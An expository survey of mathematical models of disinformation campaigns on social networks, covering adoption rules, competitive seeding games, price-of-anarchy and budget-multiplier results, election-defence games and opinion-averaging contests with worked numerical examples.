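# Game-theoretic and simulation models of disinformation campaigns on social networks

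## What a model of a disinformation campaign contains

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent. An information operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or group to influence what a population believes or does. It may use disinformation, but true stories chosen for their effect can also be very effective. Researchers in economics, computer science, sociology and physics study these efforts with mathematical models in which rival actors use limited resources to influence the opinions of people connected in a social network.

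Every model of a disinformation campaign has five parts. The campaigners are outside actors with a goal, such as a government that wants a foreign public to turn against a treaty, or a health agency that wants people to stop believing a rumour. Each campaigner has a budget, which may be the number of people it can win over at the start (its "seeds"), the number of messages it can send, or the weight it has in what people hear. The network is a map of who listens to whom. The adoption rule is an assumption about how a person changes opinion in response to campaigners and neighbours (anyone that person listens to). Finally, the researcher picks an outcome to score, which may be the average opinion, the number of adopters, votes, or polarisation, meaning how far the population has split into opposed camps.

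Modelers can build each part in many ways. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists networks in which everyone hears everyone (easy to solve on paper), networks with random links, networks with a few heavily connected hubs, and networks that researchers reconstruct from social media records. Opinions can be a yes or no, a point on a survey scale, or any number between 0 and 1. The choice of opinion format affects the scoring, because a yes/no model cannot represent someone becoming slightly more suspicious of vaccines.

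None of the basic adoption rules includes a variable for whether a message is true, so the equations for an anti-vaccine campaign can also describe a vaccination drive. The researcher makes the model about disinformation by interpreting the players that way, and sometimes by adding elements such as fact-checkers or people who learn to doubt their sources.

### The campaigners' game

Suppose two campaigners, A and B, can each campaign in only one of two towns. North has 60 undecided people and South has 40. A campaigner alone in a town wins all of its undecided people. If both choose the same town, each wins half of its undecided people and neither reaches the other town. Each wants to win as many people as possible. The table lists A's winnings first and B's second.

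| | B works North | B works South |
|---|---|---|
| A works North | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| A works South | 40, 60 | 20, 20 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. "A in North, B in South" is an equilibrium because A would drop from 60 people to 20 by moving, and B from 40 to 30. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and the game doesn't determine which of the two will happen. In a third equilibrium, each campaigner picks at random, choosing North four times out of five. Each then wins 36 people on average, fewer than by taking South unopposed, because they choose the same place 68% of the time.

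In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. If A moves first, it takes North and B settles for South, which removes the ambiguity. A gains 20 more people by moving first than by moving second.

With everything else unchanged, each campaigner could be scored on its lead over the rival, as in an election, rather than on its own total. North then becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, so both go there, the lead is zero, and neither campaigns in South. The order of moves also stops mattering. A finding such as "the first mover wins" can therefore depend on how the researcher chose to score the campaigners.

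### Five adoption rules

In the two towns, a visit converted everyone, which is unrealistic. The standard rules make conversion harder. For example, suppose a person called Mia has not adopted a false belief, but two of her five neighbours have.

Under a threshold rule, Mia adopts once a large enough share of her neighbours have. With m believers among her k neighbours and a threshold φ:

Mia adopts if m/k ≥ φ, and otherwise stays as she is.

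If her threshold is 0.5 she does not move, since 2/5 is 0.4. One more believer takes the share to 0.6 and she adopts.

The rule comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before joining, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the rest follow one by one. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, nobody joins the instigator and the riot ends with one rioter, although the two crowds differ in only one person's threshold. Granovetter also listed rumours as an application, with credulity in place of willingness to riot.

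In Granovetter's riot model, each person responds to the whole crowd. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, had each person respond only to their own neighbours and made adoption permanent. A belief held by one person can then start to spread only through people who will adopt it after a single neighbour does. These are people whose threshold φ is at most 1/k, where k is their number of neighbours, and a large cascade needs them to be linked to one another. People with more neighbours are harder to tip because each neighbour makes up a smaller share of the total. Watts found that large cascades occur only in a middle range of connectivity, because very sparse networks have too few links to carry them and a single neighbour has little influence in dense ones.

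The voter rule has no tipping point. At each step a person picked at random copies a neighbour picked at random, so when Mia's turn comes:

probability that Mia adopts = m/k

In the voter model, which probability theorists introduced in the 1970s, a person copies the belief of a randomly chosen neighbour. If two of Mia's five neighbours believe a claim, she has a 40% chance of copying a believer, and each extra believer among the five adds 20 points. Starnini and colleagues report that if everyone has equally many neighbours, the chance that a belief eventually takes over the whole population equals its starting share. A campaigner who plants the belief in 5% of people at random therefore has a 5% chance of eventually convincing everyone.

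In the other rules, an opinion is a number from 0 (sure the claim is false) to 1 (sure it is true). Suppose Mia starts at 0.2 and listens to two friends, who are at 0.6 and 1.0. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) presents the rules that follow in one notation, where xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t and aᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on j's opinion.

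The DeGroot rule makes each new opinion a weighted average of the opinions a person listens to, usually including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t), with weights that add up to 1

If Mia gives herself a weight of 0.5 and each friend 0.25, her opinion moves to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.5. The psychologist John French proposed the idea in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed it in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to pool their judgements. It suits that purpose because the whole group converges on one opinion if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and people keep some weight on their own view.

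Predicting convergence is a problem for a model of public opinion, because publics do not all converge. Hegselmann and Krause quote Robert Abelson, who was already asking in 1964 "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities kept finding.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen offered one answer. Their rule adds a permanent pull towards the opinion a person started with. The strength of that pull is the anchor weight, gᵢ:

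xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) × (the DeGroot average)

With an anchor weight of 0.4, Mia moves to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38 instead of 0.5, and her anchor of 0.2 keeps the same weight in every later round. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example in which four people with different anchor weights start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without the anchors, the same listening weights would have brought all four to 75, because the third person listens to nobody else.

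Bounded confidence is another answer to Abelson. People average only the opinions that lie within a set distance ε of their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = the plain average of all xⱼ(t) with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε, including i's own

If ε is 0.5, Mia listens to the friend at 0.6, ignores the friend at 1.0, and moves to 0.4. If ε is 0.3, she ignores both and stays at 0.2. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, credits two groups with developing such models independently around 2000. The most extreme message moves an audience furthest under DeGroot averaging, but under this rule it may not move it at all, so a campaigner does better to start close to the audience's current opinion.

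### Simple and complex contagion

A simple contagion can pass to a person from one exposure, while a complex contagion needs reinforcement from several sources. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007), which drew the distinction, stresses that repeated exposure to a single source is never enough for a complex contagion. If each contact passes on a belief with probability P, the chance that it has passed after E contacts is 1 − (1 − P)^E, or about 65% when P is 0.1 and E is 10. This is still simple contagion, because all ten contacts can be with the same person.

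An operator who poses as twenty unconnected citizens only reaches more people if a false story spreads by simple contagion. If it spreads by complex contagion, in which people typically need to hear a story from several sources before they adopt it, the twenty personas help even when they all address the same reader.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. An action may be worthwhile only if others join in. A story is more credible when different people tell it. Friends' participation makes a cause look legitimate, and excitement builds in a crowd. Credibility bears most directly on false news. In their examples, some rumours spread on first hearing, while people may repeat an urban legend only after several others confirm it. Whether a given piece of disinformation needs such confirmation is an empirical question.

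The same fractional threshold can also produce both simple and complex contagion. At a threshold of 0.25, someone with four neighbours adopts after one of them does, while someone with twenty needs five. Links between distant groups speed up a simple contagion, because one contact is enough to carry it across. Centola and Macy showed that such links can slow a complex contagion, because a lone contact in a distant group supplies only one of the sources that people there require. A complex contagion needs a wide bridge, which consists of several links between the same two groups.

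### One campaign under two rules

In a small network of five people, Carla knows everyone, Ann and Ben know each other, Dev and Ema know each other, and there are no other links. All five start with an opinion of 0, which means they reject a false claim. A campaigner has the budget to hire one person and hires Ann, who asserts the claim from then on. Ann is now a stubborn agent, a member of the network who influences others but never changes opinion. The campaigner wants to win over a majority, and counts anyone who has adopted the claim or whose opinion is above 0.5.

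The first example uses the threshold rule, with everyone's threshold at 0.6. Ben has two neighbours, Ann and Carla, and only Ann believes the claim, so his share is 0.5, which is below the threshold. The share is 0.25 for Carla and zero for Dev and Ema. Nobody changes their belief in this round or any later one, so Ann remains the only believer.

Under the DeGroot rule, let the other four give equal weight to themselves and each of their neighbours.

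| Round | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev and Ema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The campaigner has a majority by round 5 and all five people by round 9. Given enough time, everyone ends up at 1, because Ann keeps pulling them toward it without opposition.

Neither result is robust. If the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.6, Ben adopts in the first round, Carla in the second, and Dev and Ema in the third. Giving the four targets an anchor weight of 0.3 turns the DeGroot rule into Friedkin–Johnsen. Ben then settles at 0.38, Carla at 0.26 and the other two at 0.11, so the campaign fails. It also fails under plain DeGroot if the money changes Ann's mind once and leaves her open to persuasion afterwards, because everybody, including Ann, then converges on 3/17, or about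 0.18. Whether Ann is worth hiring depends on how people change their minds, which the campaigner cannot learn from the game.

### Choosing whom to seed

Choosing the best people to start a campaign with is a problem from viral marketing, where a firm gives its product to a few customers and hopes that they will talk about it. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. One player chooses k people, called seeds, to maximize the expected number of adopters. Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard in large networks, so they analysed a greedy method that repeatedly adds the person who most increases the expected number of adopters, until there are k seeds. For the spreading rules they studied, the expected number of adopters under this method is at least about 63% of what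 the best set would produce.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a seed never adds more to a large set of seeds than to a smaller one. Fixed thresholds can break that condition. In the five-person network with thresholds of 0.6, seeding only Ann or only Carla wins nobody else, but seeding both wins Ben. Kempe and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing each person's threshold at random, which restores diminishing returns on average. The marketing problem becomes a game when a second player seeds a rival belief.

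### What each kind of study can support

A theorem holds with certainty in every case that meets its conditions. For example, DeGroot averaging leads to consensus in a network of any finite size, provided that influence reaches everyone and people keep some weight on their own view. The proof does not show whether people actually form their opinions by averaging.

Researchers often turn to simulation when they can't prove how a model behaves. In an agent-based model, a computer simulates many individuals who follow set rules, and the researcher observes the collective result. Hegselmann and Krause relied on simulation for bounded confidence because the set of people each agent listens to changes as opinions change, so the usual linear mathematics no longer applies. A simulation supports claims only about the settings that the researcher ran, and a single run can mislead even about those.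 In *Cognitive cascades*, a simulation study of fake news, threshold cascades succeeded on networks of 500 agents, but results varied widely between runs. Watts used both mathematical analysis and simulation. His formula for when large cascades are possible holds for infinite networks, and he compared it with 1,000 simulated runs on networks of 10,000 people. The simulated boundary between conditions that allow large cascades and conditions that don't was close to the one his formula predicted, but not identical.

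Experiments with people can test the adoption rule itself, and they support causal claims because the experimenter decides who sees what. The messages must be chosen so that competing rules predict different responses. If a person who leans against a claim reads a message in favour and shifts towards it, the result fits both averaging and what Starnini and colleagues call directional updating, in which a message pushes people towards its own side of the neutral point wherever they stand. To separate the two, the experimenter has to send this person a message that opposes the claim more mildly than they do. Averaging predicts that the person's opposition will weaken, while directional updating predicts that it will strengthen.

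Field measurements are the only direct evidence on real campaigns, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Researchers usually see an outcome but not what would have happened otherwise, and the people they observe are not a random sample of the public. Starnini and colleagues warn that a focus on controversial topics and highly engaged users has led to some overestimates of polarisation. Nearly identical groups can also produce very different outcomes. Granovetter described two crowds that differed by a single person, and wrote that newspapers would report the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker. Similarly, a false story that reached millions and one that stopped spreading within an hour may have met equally credulous audiences.

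## Theory: competing to seed adoption

In the simplest contests to analyse, each campaigner acts only once, by converting a few people at the start. The belief then spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and nobody who adopts one side's belief later drops it or changes sides. *Competitive Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Kearns, 2012) gave a general treatment of such games. Its players are two firms, Red and Blue, that sell similar products, but the same mathematics can describe two governments that push rival false stories about who shot down an airliner.

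Each player has a fixed budget of seeds. Both know the whole network, and they place their seeds at the same time. If both pick the same person, that person's starting belief is chosen at random, with each side's chance equal to its share of the seeds placed there. Each player tries to maximize the expected number of people who adopt its belief.

### Whether to adopt, and which side to take

When someone who has not yet adopted either belief gets a turn, the model takes two steps. Let x be the share of that person's neighbours who have adopted either belief, and y the share of those adopters who are Red.

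1. The person adopts something with probability f(x), and otherwise stays undecided.
2. A person who adopts takes Red's side with probability g(y) and Blue's with probability 1 − g(y).

Goyal and Kearns call f the switching function and g the selection function. They require that f rises from 0 when no neighbour has adopted to 1 when all have, and that g treats the two sides alike, so an even split among the neighbours gives each side an even chance. Much of their analysis uses two families of curves:

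f(x) = xʳ and g(y) = yˢ / (yˢ + (1 − y)ˢ)

If r is 1, f is linear and every extra adopter among the neighbours adds the same amount. If r is below 1, f is concave and the first few adopters have the most effect. If r is above 1, f is convex and later adopters add more than early ones; for very large r, it comes close to a threshold rule. If s is 1, g is linear and a person who adopts copies a random adopter, much as in the voter rule. If s is above 1, g is polarising and the local majority wins more than its share. If s is below 1, g is equalising and favours the minority.

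Suppose Mia has five neighbours: two Red, one Blue and two undecided. If both functions are linear, she turns Red with probability 40% and Blue with probability 20%. If r and s both equal 2, her chance of adopting either falls from 60% to 36%, and Red's share of that chance rises from two thirds to four fifths, so she turns Red with probability 29% and Blue with probability 7%.

Goyal and Kearns suggest that f was concave for televisions, because a set is useful even if none of your friends own one, and friends mainly supply information. They suggest that f is convex for a social networking site, since nobody wants to be on one alone. Similarly, f would be concave for a rumour that people believe on first hearing and convex for one that needs several confirmations.

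### The price of anarchy

Two rivals who place their seeds selfishly may together reach fewer people than they could by coordinating. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the total number of adopters, Red and Blue together, under the best joint placement, divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that rivalry causes no loss.

Goyal and Kearns proved that if f is concave and g is linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4 on every network. Their proof compares an equilibrium with the best joint placement of seeds. Suppose the best placement would win 100 people. One player, say Red, wins at least 50 of them, and its seeds would win at least 50 on their own, because with these functions a player never does worse when its rival leaves. Now suppose Red moves its seeds from their equilibrium positions to its positions in the best placement, while Blue keeps its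 equilibrium seeds. Blue's presence cannot push the total below 50, so one player wins at least 25. If it is Red, Red must already have had at least 25 in equilibrium, or it would have moved. If it is Blue, Blue's equilibrium seeds would win at least 25 without Red, and adding Red's equilibrium seeds cannot lower the total. Either way, the equilibrium total is at least a quarter of the best.

He and Kempe (2013), in *Price of Anarchy for the N-Player Competitive Cascade Game*, lowered the limit from 4 to 2, extended it to any number of players, and showed that it cannot be lowered further.

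A high price of anarchy is a loss for firms. When both players spread falsehoods, it is good for the public, because the "waste" consists of people whom nobody deceived. When Red spreads a rumour and Blue a correction, nobody wants to maximise their combined total. The budget multiplier is more useful for studying propaganda.

### The budget multiplier

The budget multiplier measures how far a network magnifies an advantage in resources. If Red has the larger budget, it is

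(Red's adopters ÷ Blue's adopters) ÷ (Red's budget ÷ Blue's budget)

in whichever equilibrium makes this number largest. If Red has three times Blue's budget and ends up with twelve times as many adopters, the multiplier is 4.

With f concave and g linear, Goyal and Kearns showed that the multiplier is at most 2 on every network if the players use pure strategies, meaning they don't randomise. The bound holds because the smaller player can copy the larger player's seeding. Suppose Red has three seeds and Blue has one. Blue could put its seed on the same person as Red's most productive seed. That person would have brought in at least a third of what Red could win alone, and since the lottery gives Blue an even chance of getting them, Blue can expect at least a sixth. In equilibrium Blue cannot gain by moving, so it must already have at least a sixth of Red's total. Red therefore wins at most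 six times as much as Blue, which is twice the ratio of their budgets.

### Amplification through layers

Both guarantees fail when the functions curve in the wrong direction. A layered network is the simplest way to see why. Each person listens to everyone in the previous layer and no one else, and decides once, so the output of f or g in one layer becomes the input in the next. The table starts from a layer in which half the people have adopted, or in which Red leads Blue 60 to 40 among adopters, and follows the expected values through three more layers.

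| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share adopting, f(x) = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share adopting, f(x) = x² | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| Red : Blue, g(y) = y | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| Red : Blue, g(y) = y²/(y² + (1 − y)²) | 60:40 | 69:31 | 84:16 | 96:4 |

If everyone in one layer adopts, everyone in the next layer does too under either f, because f(1) = 1. With the convex f, a campaign that converts the whole starting layer therefore reaches everyone, while one that converts half of it has almost no adopters left three steps later. The polarising g squares Red's odds at every step, from 1.5 to 2.25, then to about 5 and about 26.

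A slight bend has the same effect over more layers. With r equal to 1.1 instead of 2, the converted share still falls from half to under 1%, but it takes 20 layers. With s equal to 1.1, the 60:40 lead grows to about 94:6 over the same distance. This is why Goyal and Kearns could prove that any r above 1 makes the price of anarchy unbounded, and that any s above 1 makes the budget multiplier unbounded even if f is linear. "Unbounded" means that for any number, there is a network on which the measure exceeds it. The theorems don't imply that such networks are common, and it is hard to think of a real public in which a story passes through 20 separate layers without anyone sharing it within their own layer or back to an earlier one.

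The result for f also depends on each person deciding only once. If people in the next layer reconsider ten times, with a fresh 25% chance of adopting each time, about 94% of them end up adopting. Goyal and Kearns note that endless reconsideration eventually converts everyone in a connected network, which makes the price of anarchy trivial. Reconsideration does not help the smaller player in the same way, because a polarising g still favours the larger player in each decision. It also does not help against a strict threshold, because someone whose threshold is above one half will refuse every time if only half of the previous layer has adopted.

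### Threshold-like adoption draws rivals together

In one of Goyal and Kearns's examples, each player has one seed and there are two separate communities, of 10 and 100 people. Each community has two leaders, and everyone else there listens to both of them and decides once whether to adopt. When f is linear, Red and Blue each seed one leader in the large community and together convert all 100 people. If adoption is instead threshold-like, so that a follower with only one converted leader adopts with a probability below 1 in 25, this outcome remains an equilibrium. But there is also an equilibrium in which both players seed the small community and get five adopters each. Neither gains by moving alone to the large community, because they would get one leader and, on average, fewer than 4 of the 98 followers. The price of anarchy is 10, since this equilibrium produces 10 adopters when 100 are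 possible.

The players in that example could have landed in a better equilibrium. Goyal, Heidari and Kearns (2014), in the journal version of *Competitive Contagion in Networks*, proved that with a convex f even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily wasteful. Their construction works roughly as follows when Blue has nine seeds and Red has one. A large layered community converts completely if all ten seeds go into its first layer, which has ten people. If one seed is missing and f(x) is x², only about one person in 700,000 adopts in the seventh layer after the first. Red could expect to win a tenth of the community by joining Blue there, but a hub elsewhere has slightly more followers than that, so Red seeds the hub whatever Blue does. Without the tenth seed, Blue's nine would win almost nobody in the community, so Blue competes for the hub too. Together they reach about a tenth of the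 people they could have reached.

The shape of f also affects where players place their seeds. Another of Goyal and colleagues' examples has many identical communities. Suppose each community has four leaders and 1,000 followers, and each player has two seeds. If f is the square root of x, a lone seed wins 500 followers, while four seeds in the same community win 250 each, so the players spread their seeds across communities. If f is x squared, a lone seed wins about 63 followers and four together still win 250 each, so with a linear g both players put all their seeds in one community. With a polarising g and unequal numbers of seeds, the player with more seeds wants to be in the same community as the other player, who wants to be in a different one.

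A campaigner facing a public with threshold-like adoption would do well to concentrate its budget and spend it close to the people it ultimately wants to reach, rather than rely on a long chain of retelling.

### How a small lead, or a good position, takes nearly everything

With a polarising g, Blue's safeguard of copying Red's best seed stops working. Goyal and Kearns's proof uses a network in which Red has three seeds and Blue has one. For example, with s = 2 and a linear f, the main community could have four leaders, two middle layers and a final layer of 257,000 people. Red takes three of the leaders, and Blue takes a separate hub with 1,000 followers. If Blue instead took the fourth leader, its odds would start at 1 to 3 and become 1 to 9, 1 to 81 and then 1 to 6,561 in successive layers. If Blue contested one of Red's leaders and won, its odds would start at 1 to 2 and fall to 1 to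 256, which would still give it no more than 1,000 people in the final layer. Blue therefore stays at its hub. Red has three of the four leaders, so it gets about 193,000 adopters in the final layer, and the budget multiplier is about 64.

An equalising g, with s below 1, can also make the multiplier unbounded, but to show this Goyal and Kearns had to assume that some people will only ever adopt one particular side. Such partisans are easy to imagine in politics.

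When f is very convex, the side with the larger budget can lose even in equilibrium, as a very contrived example shows. Suppose that people never adopt when only half of their neighbours have, and that each person in a chain listens to the previous person and to one of Red's seeds. Blue's belief starts at the head of the chain. If one person holds it, the next has an even chance of adopting it, so it reaches the end of ten links with probability 1/1,024. The large audience there nearly always adopts Red's belief, even if Blue has 100 seeds at the start and Red has only ten along the chain. Blue doesn't move its seeds because many copies of the chain share them, and removing any one seed breaks every copy.

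These results all assume fixed budgets. *New Models for Competitive Contagion* (Draief, Heidari and Kearns, 2014) instead lets players choose how many seeds to buy at a fixed price per seed. Both measures can then be unbounded for almost any adoption rule, including rules for which Goyal and Kearns had proved bounds. This version better fits a state that can increase its propaganda budget when it sees an opportunity.

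### Defending an election

A platform or election authority that is trying to stop a false story has a different aim from Red and Blue, who both want converts. *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2018) models this case as a game between an attacker and a defender, with a set of voters and a set of advertising channels. The attacker sends a fake story through a limited number of channels, and the defender protects a limited number, for instance by labelling the story or sending a counter-message. The defender tries to minimise the number of voters the attacker turns, regardless of who wins the election.

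An attack through channel u turns voter v with probability pᵤᵥ, and protection of channel u immunises that voter with probability qᵤᵥ. If the attacker picks the set of channels A and the defender picks D, the expected number of votes that change is

Σᵥ θᵥ × ∏(u in D) (1 − qᵤᵥ) × [1 − ∏(u in A) (1 − pᵤᵥ)]

Here θᵥ is 1 for voters who start out against the attacker's candidate and 0 for the rest. The first product is the chance that no protection works on the voter, and the bracket is the chance that at least one attack does. If each attack and each protection works with probability 0.2, a voter whom the attacker reaches through two channels and the defender through one changes sides with probability 0.8 × 0.36, or about 29%.

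The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium is therefore the same whether or not one side commits to its strategy first, as long as the other sees only the probabilities and not the resulting choice. Randomising can make a large difference to the outcome. Suppose two channels reach 60 and 40 voters, each side has one move, and attacks and protection always work. If the defender always guards the larger channel, the attacker takes the smaller one and wins 40 votes. If the defender guards the larger channel 60% of the time and the smaller one 40%, the attacker's expected gain is only 24 votes whichever channel it attacks. In equilibrium, the attacker targets the smaller channel 60% of the time.

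Finding the right odds is hard when there are many channels, because a side that picks 10 out of 100 has about 17 trillion options. Wilder and Vorobeychik separate two cases. When each voter uses only one channel, as when channels correspond to demographic groups, the effects add up across channels. Both sides can then learn by playing repeatedly against each other's past choices, with a little random noise, and their average play gets as close to equilibrium as desired in a reasonable computing time. When voters use several channels, protecting one changes the value of protecting another. The problem becomes APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best defence on every instance, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

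Their guarantee for overlapping channels is weaker. The algorithm holds the attacker to about twice the votes that the best defence would allow, but it needs a bigger budget to do so. The increase is logarithmic in the number of voters, and is more than sixfold for 500 voters and an error of one vote. The algorithm did much better in simulations with 100 channels, 500 voters and no extra budget, where its average result was within 6% of optimal. The researchers built the network from Yahoo records of advertisers bidding on phrases, treating phrases as channels and advertisers as voters, and drew the persuasion probabilities at random. The results therefore support the algorithm but give little evidence about how persuasive fake news is.

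In the simulations, a moderate defence budget also removed much of the damage from an attacker that used many channels, and a larger budget added little. Even a large budget achieved little against an attacker that used only a few channels, because the defender seldom guarded the right ones. A defender who knew only how voters' preferences were distributed did almost as well as one who knew each voter's preference, even if the attacker knew them all exactly. The damage rose steadily only when the defender's estimates could be wrong where errors did the most harm.

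Voters in this game receive messages from channels but don't pass them on. In an earlier paper, *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017), messages do spread between voters, but there is no defender. The difficulty of the attacker's task depends on its goal. If the attacker wants to improve its candidate's expected margin in a two-candidate race, the greedy method of Kempe and colleagues achieves at least about 63% of the best possible gain. If it wants to maximise the probability of winning, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, unless P = NP. The election itself works like a threshold, whatever rule individual voters follow. When a candidate needs ten more voters and each seed reaches only one, nine seeds don't change the result, but adding a tenth wins the election.

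This kind of hardness offers little protection because it concerns the worst cases, and Wilder and Vorobeychik's algorithms often found near-optimal attacks in practice. Other voting systems may be harder to attack in theory. *Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (2020) proves that when parties compete for several seats, even the margin cannot be efficiently approximated within any factor.

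### Relaxing the assumptions

Goyal and Kearns's f depends on the combined number of Red and Blue adopters, so a friend who adopts Blue makes Mia more likely to adopt one belief or the other. If f is convex and g is linear, that friend also raises her chance of adopting Red. Combining the two sides is reasonable for two phone networks, and may suit two conspiracy theories about the same event if hearing either one makes people doubt the official account. It is much less plausible for a rumour and its correction. Goyal and Kearns describe a rule that their two functions can't express, in which people wait until their neighbours have settled on one side. Adoption may be more likely under this rule when 20% of neighbours are Red and none are Blue than when 40% are Red and 40% are Blue. A campaigner could then block a true account just by creating disagreement, and the incentive to crowd together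 would weaken or reverse.

People also don't all start out neutral. In *Community-Based Efficient Algorithms for User-Driven Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2025), some people already lean towards A, some towards B and some towards neither, and the task is to choose B's seeds when A's are already in place. Because of these leanings, equal budgets no longer give A and B equal chances.

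The assumption that both sides know the network matters most for the extreme results. In the chain, a player who misplaces a single seed wins nothing, so an operator with only a rough map of the network could not count on that equilibrium. *When not to target negative ties?* (2025) offers a way to measure the effect of such ignorance. Two controllers compete for vote share in a network where some ties are negative, and the study compares what they win when they take account of those ties with what they win when they don't. If neither knows about the negative ties, both play the equilibrium of the wrong game, and the researchers then calculate the actual votes from the true network. Missing information about voters can be just as damaging. *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences* (Abouei Mehrizi and Coro, 2019) studies an attacker who has only probabilities for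 how people will vote. In one model, under a standard conjecture about computation, the share of the best result that any efficient algorithm can guarantee shrinks as the electorate grows. When the model is slightly relaxed, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant share.

The least realistic assumption for beliefs is that adoption is irreversible. It implies that a correction can work only by reaching people before the false story does, and that a campaign never has to be maintained. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Strategic Model of Competitive Contagion* relaxes this assumption by letting people who adopt a new product go back to the old one at a fixed rate. At some rates, the new product always dies out eventually, however well the firm chose its seeds.

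Mandal, Agrawal and Nath (2025), in *Likes, Budgets, and Equilibria*, drop the assumption that adoption is permanent. Each person has a level of awareness of each firm, which combines their neighbours' awareness with the effect of direct advertising, and firms can keep changing where they spend. A contest rule, similar in form to g, converts the competing budgets spent on a person into influence over that person. Mandal and colleagues treat this rule as something a platform can choose, because platforms decide how to allocate impressions among competing advertisers. They show that some rules lead to a single equilibrium that is also the best for the firms as a group. A platform dealing with propagandists would have a different goal, but it could also choose the rule. How strongly the larger spender dominates what people see depends on the platform's rules as well as on human psychology.

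## Theory: competing to pull an average opinion

In the seeding games, each campaigner acts once and then waits while the belief spreads. But a state broadcaster or a troll farm keeps sending messages, and much of its audience neither fully believes nor fully disbelieves them. Models in which campaigners send messages throughout the game suit this case better. In these models, people average what they hear from campaigners and neighbours, and each campaigner tries to pull the population's average opinion towards its own position.

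### The Social Influence Game

Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, built a game of this kind for any number of campaigners, which they call the Social Influence Game. Campaigner p holds a fixed position rₚ and divides its budget among the people in the network. If it spends bₚᵢ on person i, it gets that much weight in what i hears, on top of i's neighbours, whose weights add up to 1. A budget of 1 spent on one person therefore buys as much of that person's attention as all their neighbours have together. With sᵢ as the total that all campaigners spend on i, the DeGroot rule becomes

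xᵢ(t+1) = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σₚ bₚᵢrₚ] / (1 + sᵢ)

The division makes the weights add up to 1 again, so every new voice crowds out the others a little.

Opinions have settled when a further round changes nothing. Setting xᵢ(t+1) equal to xᵢ(t) and multiplying by 1 + sᵢ gives one equation for each person:

(1 + sᵢ)xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ = Σₚ bₚᵢrₚ

Let W be the matrix of listening weights, S a diagonal matrix of the totals sᵢ, I the identity matrix, and bₚ the list of campaigner p's spending. Solving all the equations together gives the steady state:

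x = (S + I − W)⁻¹ Σₚ bₚrₚ

People's starting opinions don't appear in this formula. Each round gives some weight to the campaigners, so the weight left on starting opinions shrinks toward zero in the long run. This requires only that the campaigners' influence reaches everybody, directly or through others.

### A contest over three people

Suppose A and C listen only to B, and B listens equally to A and C. One campaigner stands at +1 and the other at −1, and each has a budget of 1 to spend on one person. If the campaigner at −1 takes B and the one at +1 takes A, the equations are

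2A = B + 1

2B = (A + C)/2 − 1

C = B

Opinions settle at A = 0.2 and B = C = −0.6, with a mean of −1/3. The campaigner at −1 targets only B, but C ends up with the same opinion as B. If both campaigners target B, their influences cancel out and everyone ends at 0. Targeting B is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both campaigners do it.

That changes slightly if the campaigners can split their budgets. In equilibrium, each then spends five sixths on B and one twelfth on each of the others. When both campaigners target only B, a little more spending on B adds only a small share to what B hears, while A and C hear from no campaigner. In this game, the gain from spending a little more on someone is that person's influence on the total multiplied by the distance between their opinion and the campaigner's goal.

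### What a tiny budget does

Without the campaigner at +1, A, B and C all end up at −1, even if the other campaigner cuts its budget to 0.01, still spent on B. B then gives 99% of its attention to A and C, who aren't trying to persuade anyone, but the outcome is the same as with a budget of 100 because no other set of opinions solves the equations.

From a starting opinion of 0, the three need about 140 rounds to get halfway. If people revised their opinions once a day, many election campaigns would be over by then. The steady-state formula doesn't include time, so a study that reports only the steady state doesn't show how slow the change is.

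The result also depends on people having no lasting attachment to their earlier opinions. If each person is also permanently pulled towards a starting opinion of 0 with weight 0.5 (an anchor weight of one third for A and C), the same budget of 0.01 moves the mean only to about −0.009.

| Budget spent on B | Final mean, no anchor | Final mean, with anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.009 |
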